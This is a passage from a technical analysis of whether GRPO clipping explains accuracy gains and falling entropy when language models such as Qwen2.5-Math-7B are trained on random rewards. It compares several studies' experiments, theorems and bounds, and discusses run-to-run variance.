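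One reason to expect $P_{\text{high}}$ to be the larger total is that tokens above the range have at least 1.2 times their old probability, while tokens below it have at most 0.8 times theirs. If tokens with the same total old probability leave the range at each end, $P_{\text{high}}$ is at least 1.5 times $P_{\text{low}}$. But the first updates might raise the likely token from 0.85 to 0.90, leaving the fifteen others to share 0.10 instead of 0.15. If those fifteen all shrank by the same proportion, they would all be below their lower limits, $P_{\text{high}}$ would be zero, and the bias would push the likely token back down. The net direction depends on the model's distribution and on how chance moves the probabilities.

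Park and colleagues also find that, under random rewards, clip-high concentrates the distribution while clip-low spreads it out. In their experiments with both limits at 0.2, clip-high had the larger effect. Their proof requires one token to have most of the probability at a position. In a model with newly initialized weights, whose distribution is nearly uniform, clipping had no consistent effect on concentration. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), a theoretical study of training on rollouts from an outdated policy, derives how clipping and other parts of GRPO could reinforce a drift, but assumes the net direction instead of deriving it.

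### A choice between two equal options

With only two options, we can compare the opposing pushes directly. Suppose the likely option has a probability of 0.85 and the unlikely one 0.15. The unlikely option reaches its limits of 0.12 and 0.18 when the likely one is at 0.88 and 0.82 respectively, long before the likely one could fall to its own lower limit of 0.68. Above 0.88, the bias lowers the likely option's probability, and below 0.82 it raises it. Both points are 0.03 from the start, so the two pushes might seem to balance.

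The two pushes don't balance, because training changes the options' scores and only indirectly their probabilities. The gap between the two scores has to shrink by 0.22 to bring the likely option down to 0.82, but grow by 0.26 to bring it up to 0.88. Random changes of equal size will therefore reach 0.82 more often, which triggers the upward push. That push is also stronger. A small change in the gap changes the likely option's probability $q$ by $q(1-q)$ times as much, and the same factor determines how strongly the bias acts on the gap. The factor is 0.148 at 0.82 and 0.106 at 0.88, so it is 40% larger at 0.82. Both effects favor the option that was likelier at the start. If the options start at 0.5 each, the pushes balance and the bias favors neither.

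Oertell, Zhan and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with a two-armed bandit, a problem with a single decision between two options, called arms, each of which gives a reward. They made the arms equally good on average, so a learner had no reason to prefer one. They compared GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes a choice more or less likely according to its reward, without ratios or clipping. GRPO drifted towards the arm it was more likely to choose at the start, whereas REINFORCE showed no such tendency.

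The comparison with REINFORCE matters because random changes alone can look like a preference. If a policy starts with a probability of 0.85 on one arm and changes at random until it settles on an arm, it will usually settle on that one because it started closer to it. Noise can also change how concentrated a policy is without favoring an arm. Chen and colleagues calculate that, without clipping, a two-armed policy becomes slightly more concentrated on average if its likelier arm has a probability below 0.824, and slightly less concentrated above that. This effect is proportional to the square of the step size, so the first-order calculation that gives a zero gradient doesn't include it.

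The bandit has no text, mathematics or pretraining, so recalled answers or skill at writing code can't explain the drift. The result is good evidence that an algorithm can favor an initially likely choice even when the rewards don't favor it, but weaker evidence that clipping is responsible, because GRPO also divides advantages by their standard deviation and REINFORCE does not. Oertell and colleagues blame heuristics such as clipping or normalization, without separating the two. If both arms draw their rewards from the same distribution, normalization leaves the average advantage at zero and can't cause a first-order drift, but equal average rewards alone don't guarantee this. Running GRPO on the same bandit with normalization but without clipping would separate the two causes.

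### Repeated passes and small steps

The derivation also requires a token's advantage to be independent of its ratio, which is no longer true when the program goes over the same rollouts twice. A positive advantage will probably have raised a token's ratio on the first pass. On the second pass, tokens above the upper limit therefore have positive advantages more often than under independence, and clipping removes their upward pushes. Fewer of these tokens have the negative advantages that would push them down, so the average downward push is weaker than $\mu$. If only a token's own rollout has moved it above the limit, its advantage must be positive, so clipping leaves it with no push in either direction. Below the lower limit, the average upward push is weaker for the same reason.

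Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by using each rollout for only one update. But then a token's probability can leave its clipping range before the token's own update only if earlier updates on other rollouts have changed the model's behavior in that token's context.

Repeated passes over the same batch can also concentrate a model, even without clipping. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other responses in a group, so its results do not carry over directly to coin tosses. In its numerical tests, reusing each batch shifted every algorithm, including REINFORCE, slightly towards concentration, because later passes fit the noise in the batch. The largest shift was 0.025 with four passes and 0.074 with eight, compared with distances of 0.50 to 1.10 between the end points of GRPO and a variant. Some concentration under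 random rewards could therefore come from reusing batches, though not in Shao and colleagues' setup.

The clipping bias also depends on step size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* proves that, with small enough steps, the expected clipped update leaves a policy unchanged exactly when the expected unclipped update does. Under random rewards, the expected unclipped update is zero for every policy, so small enough steps would produce no drift, because the ratios would never leave the clipping range. The bias can push tokens back only after noise has moved their ratios out of that range.

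In practice, few tokens reach the clipping threshold. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with settings modeled on those of Shao and colleagues and found that clipping was active for about 0.1% of tokens and never for more than 0.2%. At 0.1%, clipping affects about four tokens in a response of 4,096, the length they use in their calculations. They also derive a bound on how much clip-high changes the objective, which shows that with these settings the unclipped term is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that the correction is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal.

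This comparison covers only the sizes of the two terms and not their directions. The unclipped term is large but averages to zero, so its effects partly cancel over time, while the correction may keep pushing the same way. The sum of $n$ independent random pushes grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, and the sum of $n$ pushes in a constant direction grows as $n$. If the ratio were exactly 17 and the correction always had the same direction, the correction would match the unclipped term's total effect after about 17² = 289 updates. A run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400. This calculation shows that a small correction can't be dismissed on size alone, but it doesn't show that clipping caused the gains, because the true ratio could be much higher than the bound and the correction's direction surely varies.

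## Do the gains disappear when clipping is removed?

If clipping bias causes the gains from random rewards, those gains should disappear when clipping is removed. Three groups ran versions of this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got conflicting results. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain without clipping. Chen and colleagues found that unclipped runs often improved and that clipped runs could get worse. Oertell and colleagues found that two algorithms without clipping left the score flat, while GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another.

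### Three ways to switch clipping off

Shao and colleagues trained the model for 650 steps with rewards assigned by coin toss, and switched clipping off in three ways. In some runs they only deleted the clip function from the loss. In others they enlarged the minibatch from 128 rollouts to the full batch of 1,024, or shrank the batch to 128 rollouts. Either change leaves one update per batch, so clipping never takes effect.

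With clipping, the score rose by about 21 points, and the share of responses containing Python code rose from 65% to over 90%. Neither rose in the unclipped runs in the main comparison. The average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping but stayed roughly level without it. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the team had hoped to see clipping raise the scores by making code more likely, and that the test showed exactly this.

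Repeating the unclipped runs with other random seeds made the result less clear. A seed fixes a run's random draws, including the sampled responses and the coin tosses. When the clip function was deleted, results varied greatly between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. When the model was updated only once per batch, the score stayed within a steady range. The researchers report in their slides that, on average, there was little or no improvement without clipping.

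The steady runs are weaker evidence than they appear, because they made one update per step instead of eight. In 650 steps they made 650 updates, about as many as the standard run makes in its first 81 steps, and random rewards act slowly even in the standard run. If the updates behave like a random walk, 650 of them would move the model only about a third as far as the standard run's 5,200. These runs might therefore have changed little even if clipping had nothing to do with the gains. Training them eight times as long would be necessary to tell whether the missing clipping or the small number of updates kept them steady.

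Deleting the clip function is the cleaner test because it keeps the number of updates the same. It is also the version in which some runs succeeded, so a large gain doesn't require clipping. Clipping might still make a gain more likely, but checking that requires comparing averages over many runs.

### RLOO, REBEL and GRPO

Oertell and colleagues changed the algorithm instead of editing GRPO. One of their alternatives was RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares the reward of each response with the average reward of the other $k-1$ responses to the same problem:

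$$r_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Apart from a constant factor, RLOO's advantage is the same as GRPO's before dividing by the standard deviation. RLOO multiplies this advantage by the gradient of the response's log probability and uses no clipping, so its expected update under random rewards is zero.

The other alternative, REBEL, turns the update into a regression problem. It takes two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same problem, with rewards $r$ and $r'$, and minimizes

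$$\left( \frac{1}{\eta} \left( \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)} \right) - (r - r') \right)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. If $y$ earned a reward and $y'$ did not, the model should raise the log probability of $y$ by $\eta$ more than that of $y'$. With a fair coin, the difference in rewards is +1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the target averages out to zero.

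With both algorithms, the score rose when the rewards were correct and stayed flat when they were random. But under random rewards, the score changed considerably with GRPO and PPO, which use clipping. Oertell and colleagues again attribute this change to clipping or normalization.

Dividing by the standard deviation is an unlikely cause. With a fair coin and 16 rollouts, the standard deviation lies between 0.43 and 0.50 in about 98% of groups, so the division roughly doubles every advantage. That could make the random movements larger but couldn't give them a consistent direction. Clipping is a more plausible cause, as it was in the same researchers' two-armed bandit.

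However, these results don't show that GRPO tends to improve the model. If the expected gradient is zero, the average over many seeds should stay flat, but individual runs can still drift up or down. The RLOO and REBEL curves stayed flat, so random movement was small in those runs, while GRPO moved the model further. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another, as a larger random walk would. Clipping bias could also explain this if clipping reinforces whichever habit is more common at the time. Early noise could make a good habit common in one run and a bad one in another, and clipping would then strengthen both. Two seeds aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

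### Unclipped runs that improved

Chen and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment. They trained the same model on the same problems with coin-toss rewards, several times with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and several times without. The model got worse in some of the clipped runs and improved in many of the unclipped ones. They conclude that clip-high is not the mechanism behind the gains.

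Another twelve runs used stricter clipping, six at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and six at 0.1. At each setting, some runs failed to improve and the rest leveled off at about 70%. Stricter clipping made the successful runs more alike. When the group size was halved to eight rollouts, most runs still improved, but less steadily.

If clipping bias produced the gain, stricter clipping limits might produce a larger gain, because more tokens would cross them. Successful runs reached about 70% whatever the limit, which is weak evidence against this explanation. The untrained model already scores 69% when given the bare question, so 70% may be close to the most it can reach without learning anything new. In that case, a stronger bias could bring more runs to that level, or bring them there sooner, without raising it. The share of runs that succeed would be a more sensitive measure than the final scores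 of successful runs, but six runs per setting are too few to estimate it well.

Chen and colleagues also trained the model on past AIME problems, which are harder. With clipping, its score fluctuated over 20 passes through the data but improved little. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse.

Chen and colleagues' most informative unclipped run used a different model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is a Llama model trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients exploded and the score fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping. Clipping was therefore not needed to produce the gain here, though it may have been needed to keep it. Chen and colleagues describe clipping as a form of regularization that prevents destructive updates by limiting how far each batch can move the model.

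*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports a similar result for rewards that contain errors. It tests a method of correcting for these errors on Llama-3.2-1B with school mathematics problems. In 50-step runs, the correction helped without clipping and with two ordinary clipping settings. Clipping limits of 0.1 below and 0.15 above removed most of the benefit, and at the highest noise level the corrected method scored slightly worse than the uncorrected one (33.13% against 34.36%). In that experiment, clipping limited learning rather than causing it. The comparison with coin-toss rewards is loose, because rewards with errors still carry information the model can learn from.

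Shao and colleagues found that the model became more confident in its tokens only when clipping was on. Chen and colleagues likewise found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. The two groups agree on this effect but disagree about whether it is why the answers improve.

### How the experiments differed

Chen and colleagues warn that the three sets of results are not directly comparable. The table lists the main differences.

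| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR; past AIME exams in some runs |
| Prompt | Alibaba's default system prompt | – | default of the training program verl, with an instruction to box the answer |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Response length (tokens) | up to 4,096 | up to 1,024 | up to 4,096 |
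| Alternative to clipped GRPO | no clip function, or one update per batch | RLOO or REBEL | no clip function |
| Runs | several seeds | at least two GRPO seeds | several at ε = 0.2 and without clipping; six each at 0.15 and 0.1 |

A lower learning rate shortens the steps of a random walk, and a walk with steps one fifth as long needs 25 times as many to cover the same typical distance. The low learning rate may help explain why RLOO and REBEL stayed flat, though GRPO did not in the same study. The limit of 1,024 tokens also adds variation because it cuts off long solutions before they reach an answer. A run that happens to make the model's responses shorter could therefore raise its score without improving its reasoning.

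None of this explains why Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues got conflicting results with the same data, learning rate and clipping range. Chen and colleagues point to the prompt, saying the earlier study left out the usual instruction to box the answer. But Shao and colleagues say they used Alibaba's official system prompt and that it contains this instruction. The prompts may still have differed in wording or position, and this model is very sensitive to both. The training software could also be the cause, because clipping depends on the ratio of new to old probabilities, and programs can differ in how they calculate these probabilities.

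Gupta and Joshi call the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. This pair of studies differs much less, so chance variation between runs is a more likely explanation.

### What the 17-to-1 bound measures

Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that clipping has too little effect to matter. They rely on the bound that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clip-high.

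For one response of $L$ tokens with advantage $A$, the unclipped part $N$ is the sum of the terms $\rho_t A$. The correction $C$ is the sum of $(1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)A$ over the tokens whose ratios exceed the upper limit. With the values that the researchers use, their bound becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|N|}{\mathbb{E}|C|} \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}|A|\,(1 - c\,\eta^2)}{M \left( \sqrt{2p\,R\,\phi(R)/L} \,+\, (R - 1 - \varepsilon)\sqrt{p} \right)}$$

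Here $p = 0.001$ is the share of tokens above the limit, $M = 3.75$ is the largest possible advantage in a group of 16, and $\eta = 5 \times 10^{-7}$ is the learning rate. The largest possible ratio is $R = e^{\eta/\pi_{\min}}$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability a token can have. The other two terms are $\phi(R) = R \ln R - R + 1$ and $c = 1/(8\pi_{\min}^2)$. Chen and colleagues set $\pi_{\min}$ to one in a million, which makes $R$ about 1.65. The numerator is then 0.937 and the denominator 0.0546, so the quotient is 17.15.

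A simpler calculation with the same inputs gives a much higher figure. A token above the limit can contribute at most $M(R-1-\varepsilon)$, or about 1.68, to the correction, and only one token in a thousand is above the limit. The correction therefore averages at most 0.0017 per token, and the unclipped part is at least 550 times as large.

Both figures depend on the smallest probability, and the assumed value of one in a million can't be right for the whole vocabulary. Qwen2.5 models have about 150,000 tokens in their vocabulary. If each had at least that probability, the less likely tokens would have a total probability of about 0.15, and no token could have a probability much above 0.85. But language models are often almost certain of the next token. If the smallest probability is one in ten million, $R$ rises to 148 and the formula no longer guarantees that the unclipped part is larger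 at all.

A more basic problem is that the bound compares values of the objective, while training follows its gradient. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.21. Clipping lowers its contribution to the objective from 1.21 to 1.20, a change of less than 1%, but reduces its contribution to the gradient to zero. The share of affected tokens is therefore a better measure of the strength of clipping than the size of the correction.

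By that measure, clipping removes roughly one push in a thousand. This could still matter over a whole run if the effect keeps the same direction. Suppose each rollout gives the model a random push of size 1, and clipping adds 0.001 in a constant direction. Over a run of 300 steps, which uses 307,200 rollouts, the random pushes add up to about $\sqrt{307{,}200} \approx 554$. Clipping adds about 307, more than half as much.

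Both totals are probably too high, because clipping's effect varies in direction and the random contributions to the update from tokens in the same rollout partly cancel. The low activation rate therefore doesn't rule out clipping as an explanation for the gains, but it doesn't support it either.

### How a random walk can look like learning

Individual runs are a poor guide because random training can change a model's score by a lot. A simple model of a single habit shows how. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in 65% of its responses, and Shao and colleagues report an accuracy of 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it. Suppose random updates move the gap between the scores of the two options up or down with no preferred direction, until the model uses code either 95% or 5% of the time. The gap starts at 0.62 and ends at +2.94 or −2.94, so the probability that code wins is

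$$\frac{2.94 + 0.62}{2 \times 2.94} \approx 0.61$$

If training doesn't change the accuracy of answers with code or of answers without it, runs that end up using code gain about 10 points and the others lose about 20. Most runs improve, but the average change is a loss of about two points. In a set of six runs, the chance that at least four improve is more than one half, and the chance that at least five improve is about a quarter.

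The actual gains were larger than 10 points, so a change in how often the model used code can't fully explain them. But the calculation shows that unclipped runs could improve often even if the average gain were zero, which would be consistent with Shao and colleagues' claim. The same caution applies to clipped training. Shao and colleagues' four runs with different nonzero reward probabilities all improved, but under the calculation's assumptions this would happen by luck about 13% of the time. They also found consistent gains when they repeated the standard run with several seeds, which is stronger evidence that clipped training systematically improves performance. However, some of Chen and colleagues' clipped runs declined, which is evidence against a systematic improvement.

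Experiments with more seeds confirm that results vary widely between runs. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint 16 times with random rewards, using stored responses from an earlier checkpoint. Before this training, it scored 13.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. The best run reached 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points, and the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. When they trained the checkpoint on its own new responses instead, four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the average gain across all eight was 26.8 points.

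Reporting the best run makes the problem worse. If final scores vary around the starting score with a standard deviation of 10 points and no average gain, the best of eight runs will be about 14 points above the start, and the best of 32 about 21 points. Some graphs by Mao and colleagues show the highest score of any run at each step. Such a curve can rise even if no single run follows it, so the averages they also report are more useful for judging whether training helps.

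Choosing the best checkpoint within a run by its test score has a similar effect. For a random walk with no drift, the expected final change is zero, but the expected maximum along the way is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the final change. If that standard deviation is 10 points, the best checkpoints will show an average gain of about eight points from noise alone. Training on random rewards would then look useful, and a large gain early in a run would look like rapid learning.

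Shao and colleagues avoid this by reporting the score at the final step, averaged over ten steps. Park and colleagues use a stricter procedure for a clipping experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They train each configuration three times, average the scores at steps 190, 200 and 210 in each run, and report the mean and standard deviation across runs. They use the same steps for every configuration, so none can rank first just because its score was taken at a lucky peak.

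The same procedure with more runs could settle whether clipping raises the average gain from random rewards. In the simple model of code use, final scores have a standard deviation of about 14.5 points. With six runs per group, the difference between the clipped and unclipped averages would have a standard error of more than eight points. To detect a true difference of 15 points four times out of five, an experimenter would need about 15 runs per group. At the speed that Shao and colleagues report, those 30 runs would take a month on eight A100 GPUs.

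## Why does the model's entropy fall under random rewards?

When a model trains on random rewards with the usual clipping limits, its entropy falls, although a well-known formula predicts it will stay the same.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, estimate how much one update changes the entropy of a model's responses. Chen and colleagues restate their formula, leaving out the step size, as

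$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x),\ A(x, y)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if likely responses tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones. The update then makes the likely responses even more likely, and entropy falls. If unlikely responses tend to have higher advantages, entropy rises.

Suppose a model answers 17 × 6 with 102 in 70% of its responses and 92 in the other 30%, and let each advantage be the reward minus the average reward. A correct checker gives 102 an advantage of 0.3 and 92 an advantage of −0.7. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then 0.18, so entropy falls. A checker that accepts only 92 gives a covariance of −0.18, so entropy rises. If a coin flip decides the reward, both answers have an expected advantage of zero, so the covariance is zero on average.

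Chen and colleagues point out that the formula leaves out clipping and any change that isn't proportional to the step size. Both omissions matter under random rewards, because clipping adds a change proportional to the step size, and random steps cause a change proportional to the square of the step size even when clipping is off.

### How each limit changes entropy

Park and colleagues calculate the effect of clipping on the entropy at a single position in a response. They do so for two simplified training algorithms: ordinary gradient ascent and the natural policy gradient, which multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on its push. Under random rewards, the part of the change that doesn't involve clipping is zero on average. For the natural policy gradient, the rest is

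$$\Delta H \approx \eta\, \mu\, d\, \Big( P_{\text{low}}\, (S_{\text{low}} - H) \;-\; P_{\text{high}}\, (S_{\text{high}} - H) \Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $d$ measures how often responses reach this position. As in the clipping bias formula, $\mu$ is the average of the advantage's positive part, and $P_{\text{low}}$ and $P_{\text{high}}$ are the total probabilities of the tokens beyond each limit. The surprisal of a token, $-\log \pi$, is large for rare tokens. The entropy $H$ is the average surprisal over all tokens at the position, and $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the average surprisals over the tokens beyond each limit. All three averages are weighted by the tokens' current probabilities.

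Clip-low leaves a net upward push on tokens whose probability has fallen too far. If these tokens are more surprising than average, the push moves probability towards rare tokens and raises entropy. Clip-high leaves a net downward push on tokens whose probability has risen too far. If these are also more surprising than average, the push moves probability away from rare tokens and lowers entropy. Under the theorem, the two limits therefore have opposite effects on entropy if $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are both at least as large as $H$.

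The earlier example of a position with one likely token and fifteen rare ones meets this condition. After the random updates, its entropy is 0.82. The five raised tokens each have a surprisal of 4.20 and have a total probability of 0.075, while the five lowered ones each have a surprisal of 5.30 and have a total probability of 0.025. Leaving out the common factor $\eta \mu d$, clip-low adds 0.025 × (5.30 − 0.82) = 0.112 to the entropy and clip-high subtracts 0.075 × (4.20 − 0.82) = 0.254, for a net change of −0.142. Clip-high has the larger effect because the raised tokens have three times the probability of the lowered ones, which outweighs their lower surprisal.

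For ordinary gradient ascent, the update to a token's score also depends on the token's current probability. The theorem has the same form, but $Q = \pi(\log \pi + H)$ replaces surprisal, with the sign reversed. In the example, the net change is −0.027, a smaller change in the same direction.

### Which distributions meet the condition?

The condition can fail when a distribution is nearly uniform. Suppose ten tokens each have a probability of 0.10, and random updates raise one of them to 0.13 while the other nine shrink equally. The raised token's surprisal is then 2.04, below the entropy of 2.30. Because it is now the most likely token, clip-high's downward push on it makes the distribution more even and raises entropy. This fits the lack of a consistent effect in Park and colleagues' newly initialized model.

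Park and colleagues prove that the condition holds if one token is dominant enough. They consider a single update on one sampled token, which they assume is the dominant one. They first show that this update can't move the dominant token outside its clipping range, so only rarer tokens can be beyond a limit. They then show that each of these rarer tokens has a surprisal above the entropy, so both averages must be above it too.

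For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, about the size of Qwen2.5's, the proof's formulas require the dominant token to have a probability of about 98.7%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the share of positions where the top token had a probability of at least 99% rose from 63% to 86% over 360 training steps. The proof thus applies to most positions, but these generally have the least entropy to lose. Most of the uncertainty is at positions where several tokens are plausible, for which the proof gives no guarantee.

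In the first version of their paper, Park and colleagues concede that counterexamples exist, and they estimate both sides of the condition during training on random rewards. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the estimates satisfied the condition throughout training with both algorithms. The estimates are averages, so the condition could still have failed at individual positions.

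### Entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models

Park and colleagues ran their random-reward experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and decided each reward by a fair coin flip. They sampled eight rollouts for each of 512 problems per batch and made 16 updates on each batch. This was twice as many updates as Shao and colleagues made, which gave the ratios more chances to leave the clipping range. The loss had no term that directly rewarded or penalized entropy.

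Entropy fell in all three models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The Qwen and Llama runs had both limits at 0.2. The OLMo 2 run used 0.1 because the model changed slowly, so its curve doesn't show how fast its entropy would fall at the usual setting. Shao and colleagues found little or no benefit from random rewards in the Llama and OLMo families, which suggests that falling entropy alone doesn't produce a gain.

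The distribution of the rewards made little difference. The Qwen model's entropy also fell with coins that gave a reward 30% or 70% of the time, and with rewards drawn from a normal distribution. The theorem assumes that the advantages are symmetric around zero, which is not true for a biased coin. But the calculation, like the one for the clipping bias, only requires that they average zero.

The most convincing evidence comes from changing one limit at a time. Tightening clip-low raised the Qwen model's entropy, and tightening clip-high lowered it. With clip-high off and clip-low at 0.2, entropy rose during training. With clip-high on and a sufficiently tight clip-low, it stayed roughly level. The rewards were random in all of these runs, so they can't by themselves explain why entropy changed differently between runs. The limits had the same effects on the Llama model. In the revised version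 of the paper, the Qwen curves are averages over three runs, and the result also holds with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

### The effect of a single update

The theorems assume that each context has its own scores, so an update in one context can't affect another. In a real model, all contexts share parameters, and the AdamW optimizer combines each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones. Park and colleagues therefore tested the effect of clipping directly on Qwen2.5-3B.

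They made one ordinary update, then copied the model and the optimizer's state. They made the next update four times from this copy, using the same data each time: without clipping, with clip-low only, with clip-high only, and with both. They then measured the entropy of the four resulting models on the same stored text. The table compares these measurements with the theorems' predictions.

| Method | Effect of clip-low (thousandths) | Effect of clip-high (thousandths) | Size of clip-high's effect relative to clip-low's |
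|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem, ordinary gradient | +0.07 | −0.17 | 2.3 |
| Theorem, natural gradient | +0.62 | −1.06 | 1.7 |
| AdamW, other limit off | +0.54 | −1.57 | 2.9 |
| AdamW, other limit on | +0.64 | −1.48 | 2.3 |

The theorems' figures leave out the learning rate, so only their signs and relative sizes can be compared with the AdamW results. The signs match in all four rows, and clip-high always has the larger effect. With both limits on, one AdamW update left entropy about 0.0009 lower than it would have been without clipping. The difference is small, but a run contains thousands of updates.

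The test uses the same text for all four models, so any difference in entropy must come from a change in the model's distribution in given contexts. An ordinary entropy curve averages over positions in the model's latest responses, so it can also fall because the model has started to write more predictable text, even if its distribution in any given context hasn't changed. However, the advantages in this test came from correct rewards, and the relative size of the two effects may be different with coin-toss rewards.

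### Why does clip-high have the larger effect?

Park and colleagues prove the direction of each effect but not which is stronger. Simple arithmetic suggests why one might be stronger, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

Training changes a token's score, and for a rare token the logarithm of its probability changes by nearly the same amount. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the logarithm reaches the upper limit after rising by $\ln 1.2 = 0.18$ and the lower one after falling by $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$. The upper limit is closer, so random changes that are equally likely in both directions cross it more often.

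If changes in log-probability follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 3.4% of rare tokens end up above the upper limit and 1.3% below the lower one. The tokens above the upper limit have also gained probability, while those below the lower limit have lost it. If all the tokens started with the same probability, $P_{\text{high}}$ would therefore be about 4.3 times $P_{\text{low}}$. This ratio depends on the assumed standard deviation, so its similarity to the ratios in the table is not evidence for the explanation.

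Unequal distances are probably not the whole reason. The distances are much closer to each other with limits of 0.9 and 1.1 (0.105 and 0.095), yet the OLMo 2 model's entropy still fell at this setting. Moving the upper limit to 1.25 would test the role of distance, because 1.25 is as far from 1 on a logarithmic scale as 0.8 is. Clip-high's lead should then shrink but not disappear, because the tokens above their limits would still have more probability.

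### How random steps change entropy without clipping

The two-armed policy described earlier shows why entropy can change on average even without clipping. If its options have probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, the gap between their scores is $\ln(\beta/(1-\beta))$. Entropy is a bell-shaped function of this gap, with its peak at zero, where the options are equally likely.

Entropy peaks when the policy is even. Near the peak, a random step in either direction lowers entropy. Far from the peak, the curve bends upwards, so a step towards it raises entropy more than an equal step away lowers it. Random steps favor neither direction, but on average they make an even policy more concentrated and a very concentrated policy more even.

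Chen and colleagues prove this for a one-token response and any number of options. The average change in entropy from one update is

$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta H) = -c_G\, \Phi(\pi)\, \eta^2 + \text{terms of order } \eta^4, \qquad c_G = \frac{1 - 2^{1-G}}{2G}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in a group. The main text of their paper omits the 2 in the denominator, but the proof includes it. With 16 rollouts, $c_G$ is about 0.031. The sign of the change depends on $\Phi$, which measures how uneven the policy is. For two options,

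$$\Phi = 1 + (1 - 2\beta) \ln \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, the logarithm is zero and $\Phi$ is 1, so entropy falls. At $\beta = 0.9$, $\Phi$ is 1 − 0.8 × 2.197 = −0.76, so entropy rises. $\Phi$ changes sign at $\beta = 0.824$, the threshold given earlier, and at $\beta = 1 - 0.824 = 0.176$.

A larger step shows the same pattern. Suppose the gap between the scores grows or shrinks by 0.5 with equal probability. If the policy starts at a probability of 0.5, its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.663 in either case. If it starts at 0.9, the probability rises to 0.937 or falls to 0.845, and the entropy changes from 0.325 to 0.236 or 0.431, respectively. The average entropy after the step is 0.333, slightly higher than at the start.

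With $n$ options, the formula becomes

$$\Phi = n - 1 - n\,(\bar S - H)$$

where $\bar S$ is the plain average of the options' surprisals, in which a rare token counts as much as a common one. Entropy rises on average if $\bar S$ exceeds $H$ by more than $1 - 1/n$. At the position with sixteen tokens, before any update, $\bar S$ is 4.33 and $H$ is 0.83, so random steps without clipping would raise entropy. At almost any position, a language model gives tiny probabilities to nearly all of its vocabulary, which makes $\bar S$ very large. The theorem thus leads one to expect rising entropy in most contexts when clipping is off.

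Chen and colleagues tested this prediction by simulating the two-option policy, with ten trials from a fairly even start and ten from a very uneven one. Entropy grew only in the uneven case. They also estimated $\Phi$ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training problems, using 64 responses to each, and got a negative value for 358 of the problems. These estimates are rough because $\Phi$ depends heavily on rare responses, and a sample of 64 contains almost none of them.

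The theorem is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. With the values Chen and colleagues use for their training runs, the leading term can raise entropy by at most about 0.000000017 per update, or 0.00004 over 2,400 updates. Their bound on the remaining terms is about twice as large as the leading term, so the theorem doesn't strictly guarantee even the direction at these values. Part of the problem is that they use AdamW's learning rate as $\eta$. The two aren't equivalent, because $\eta$ multiplies the advantages directly in the theorem, whereas AdamW rescales every step.

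### Training with and without clipping

Chen and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the entropy change when clip-high is on, by adding a term for clipping to the result without clipping. Using values from their experiments, they calculate that entropy must fall on average by at least 0.00000015 per update. The bound leaves out clip-low, which Park and colleagues say would push entropy up.

The entropy bound also depends on a questionable assumption. Chen and colleagues assume that ratios above the upper limit exceed it by about 10 on average, so those tokens have become about eleven times as likely within one batch. But their 17-to-1 bound, in the same paper, assumes that no ratio can be above 1.65. If the average excess were less than about 4.3, the entropy bound would no longer guarantee a fall. The theorem of Park and colleagues gives a firmer reason to expect entropy to fall, because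 it treats the two limits separately and they tested its predictions for each.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that entropy changed as predicted in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It fell with clipping and rose without it, both on the original training problems and on harder ones from past AIME exams. They suggest that random rewards without clipping could restore variety to a model whose entropy has collapsed.

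In Shao and colleagues' unclipped runs, by contrast, the average probability of the sampled tokens stayed roughly level. That average differs from entropy, which also depends on how the model spreads probability over tokens it didn't sample. The difference could also come from chance variation between runs, because without clipping the theory predicts only a weak average effect, whose direction varies by context.

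## When does a more concentrated distribution give better answers?

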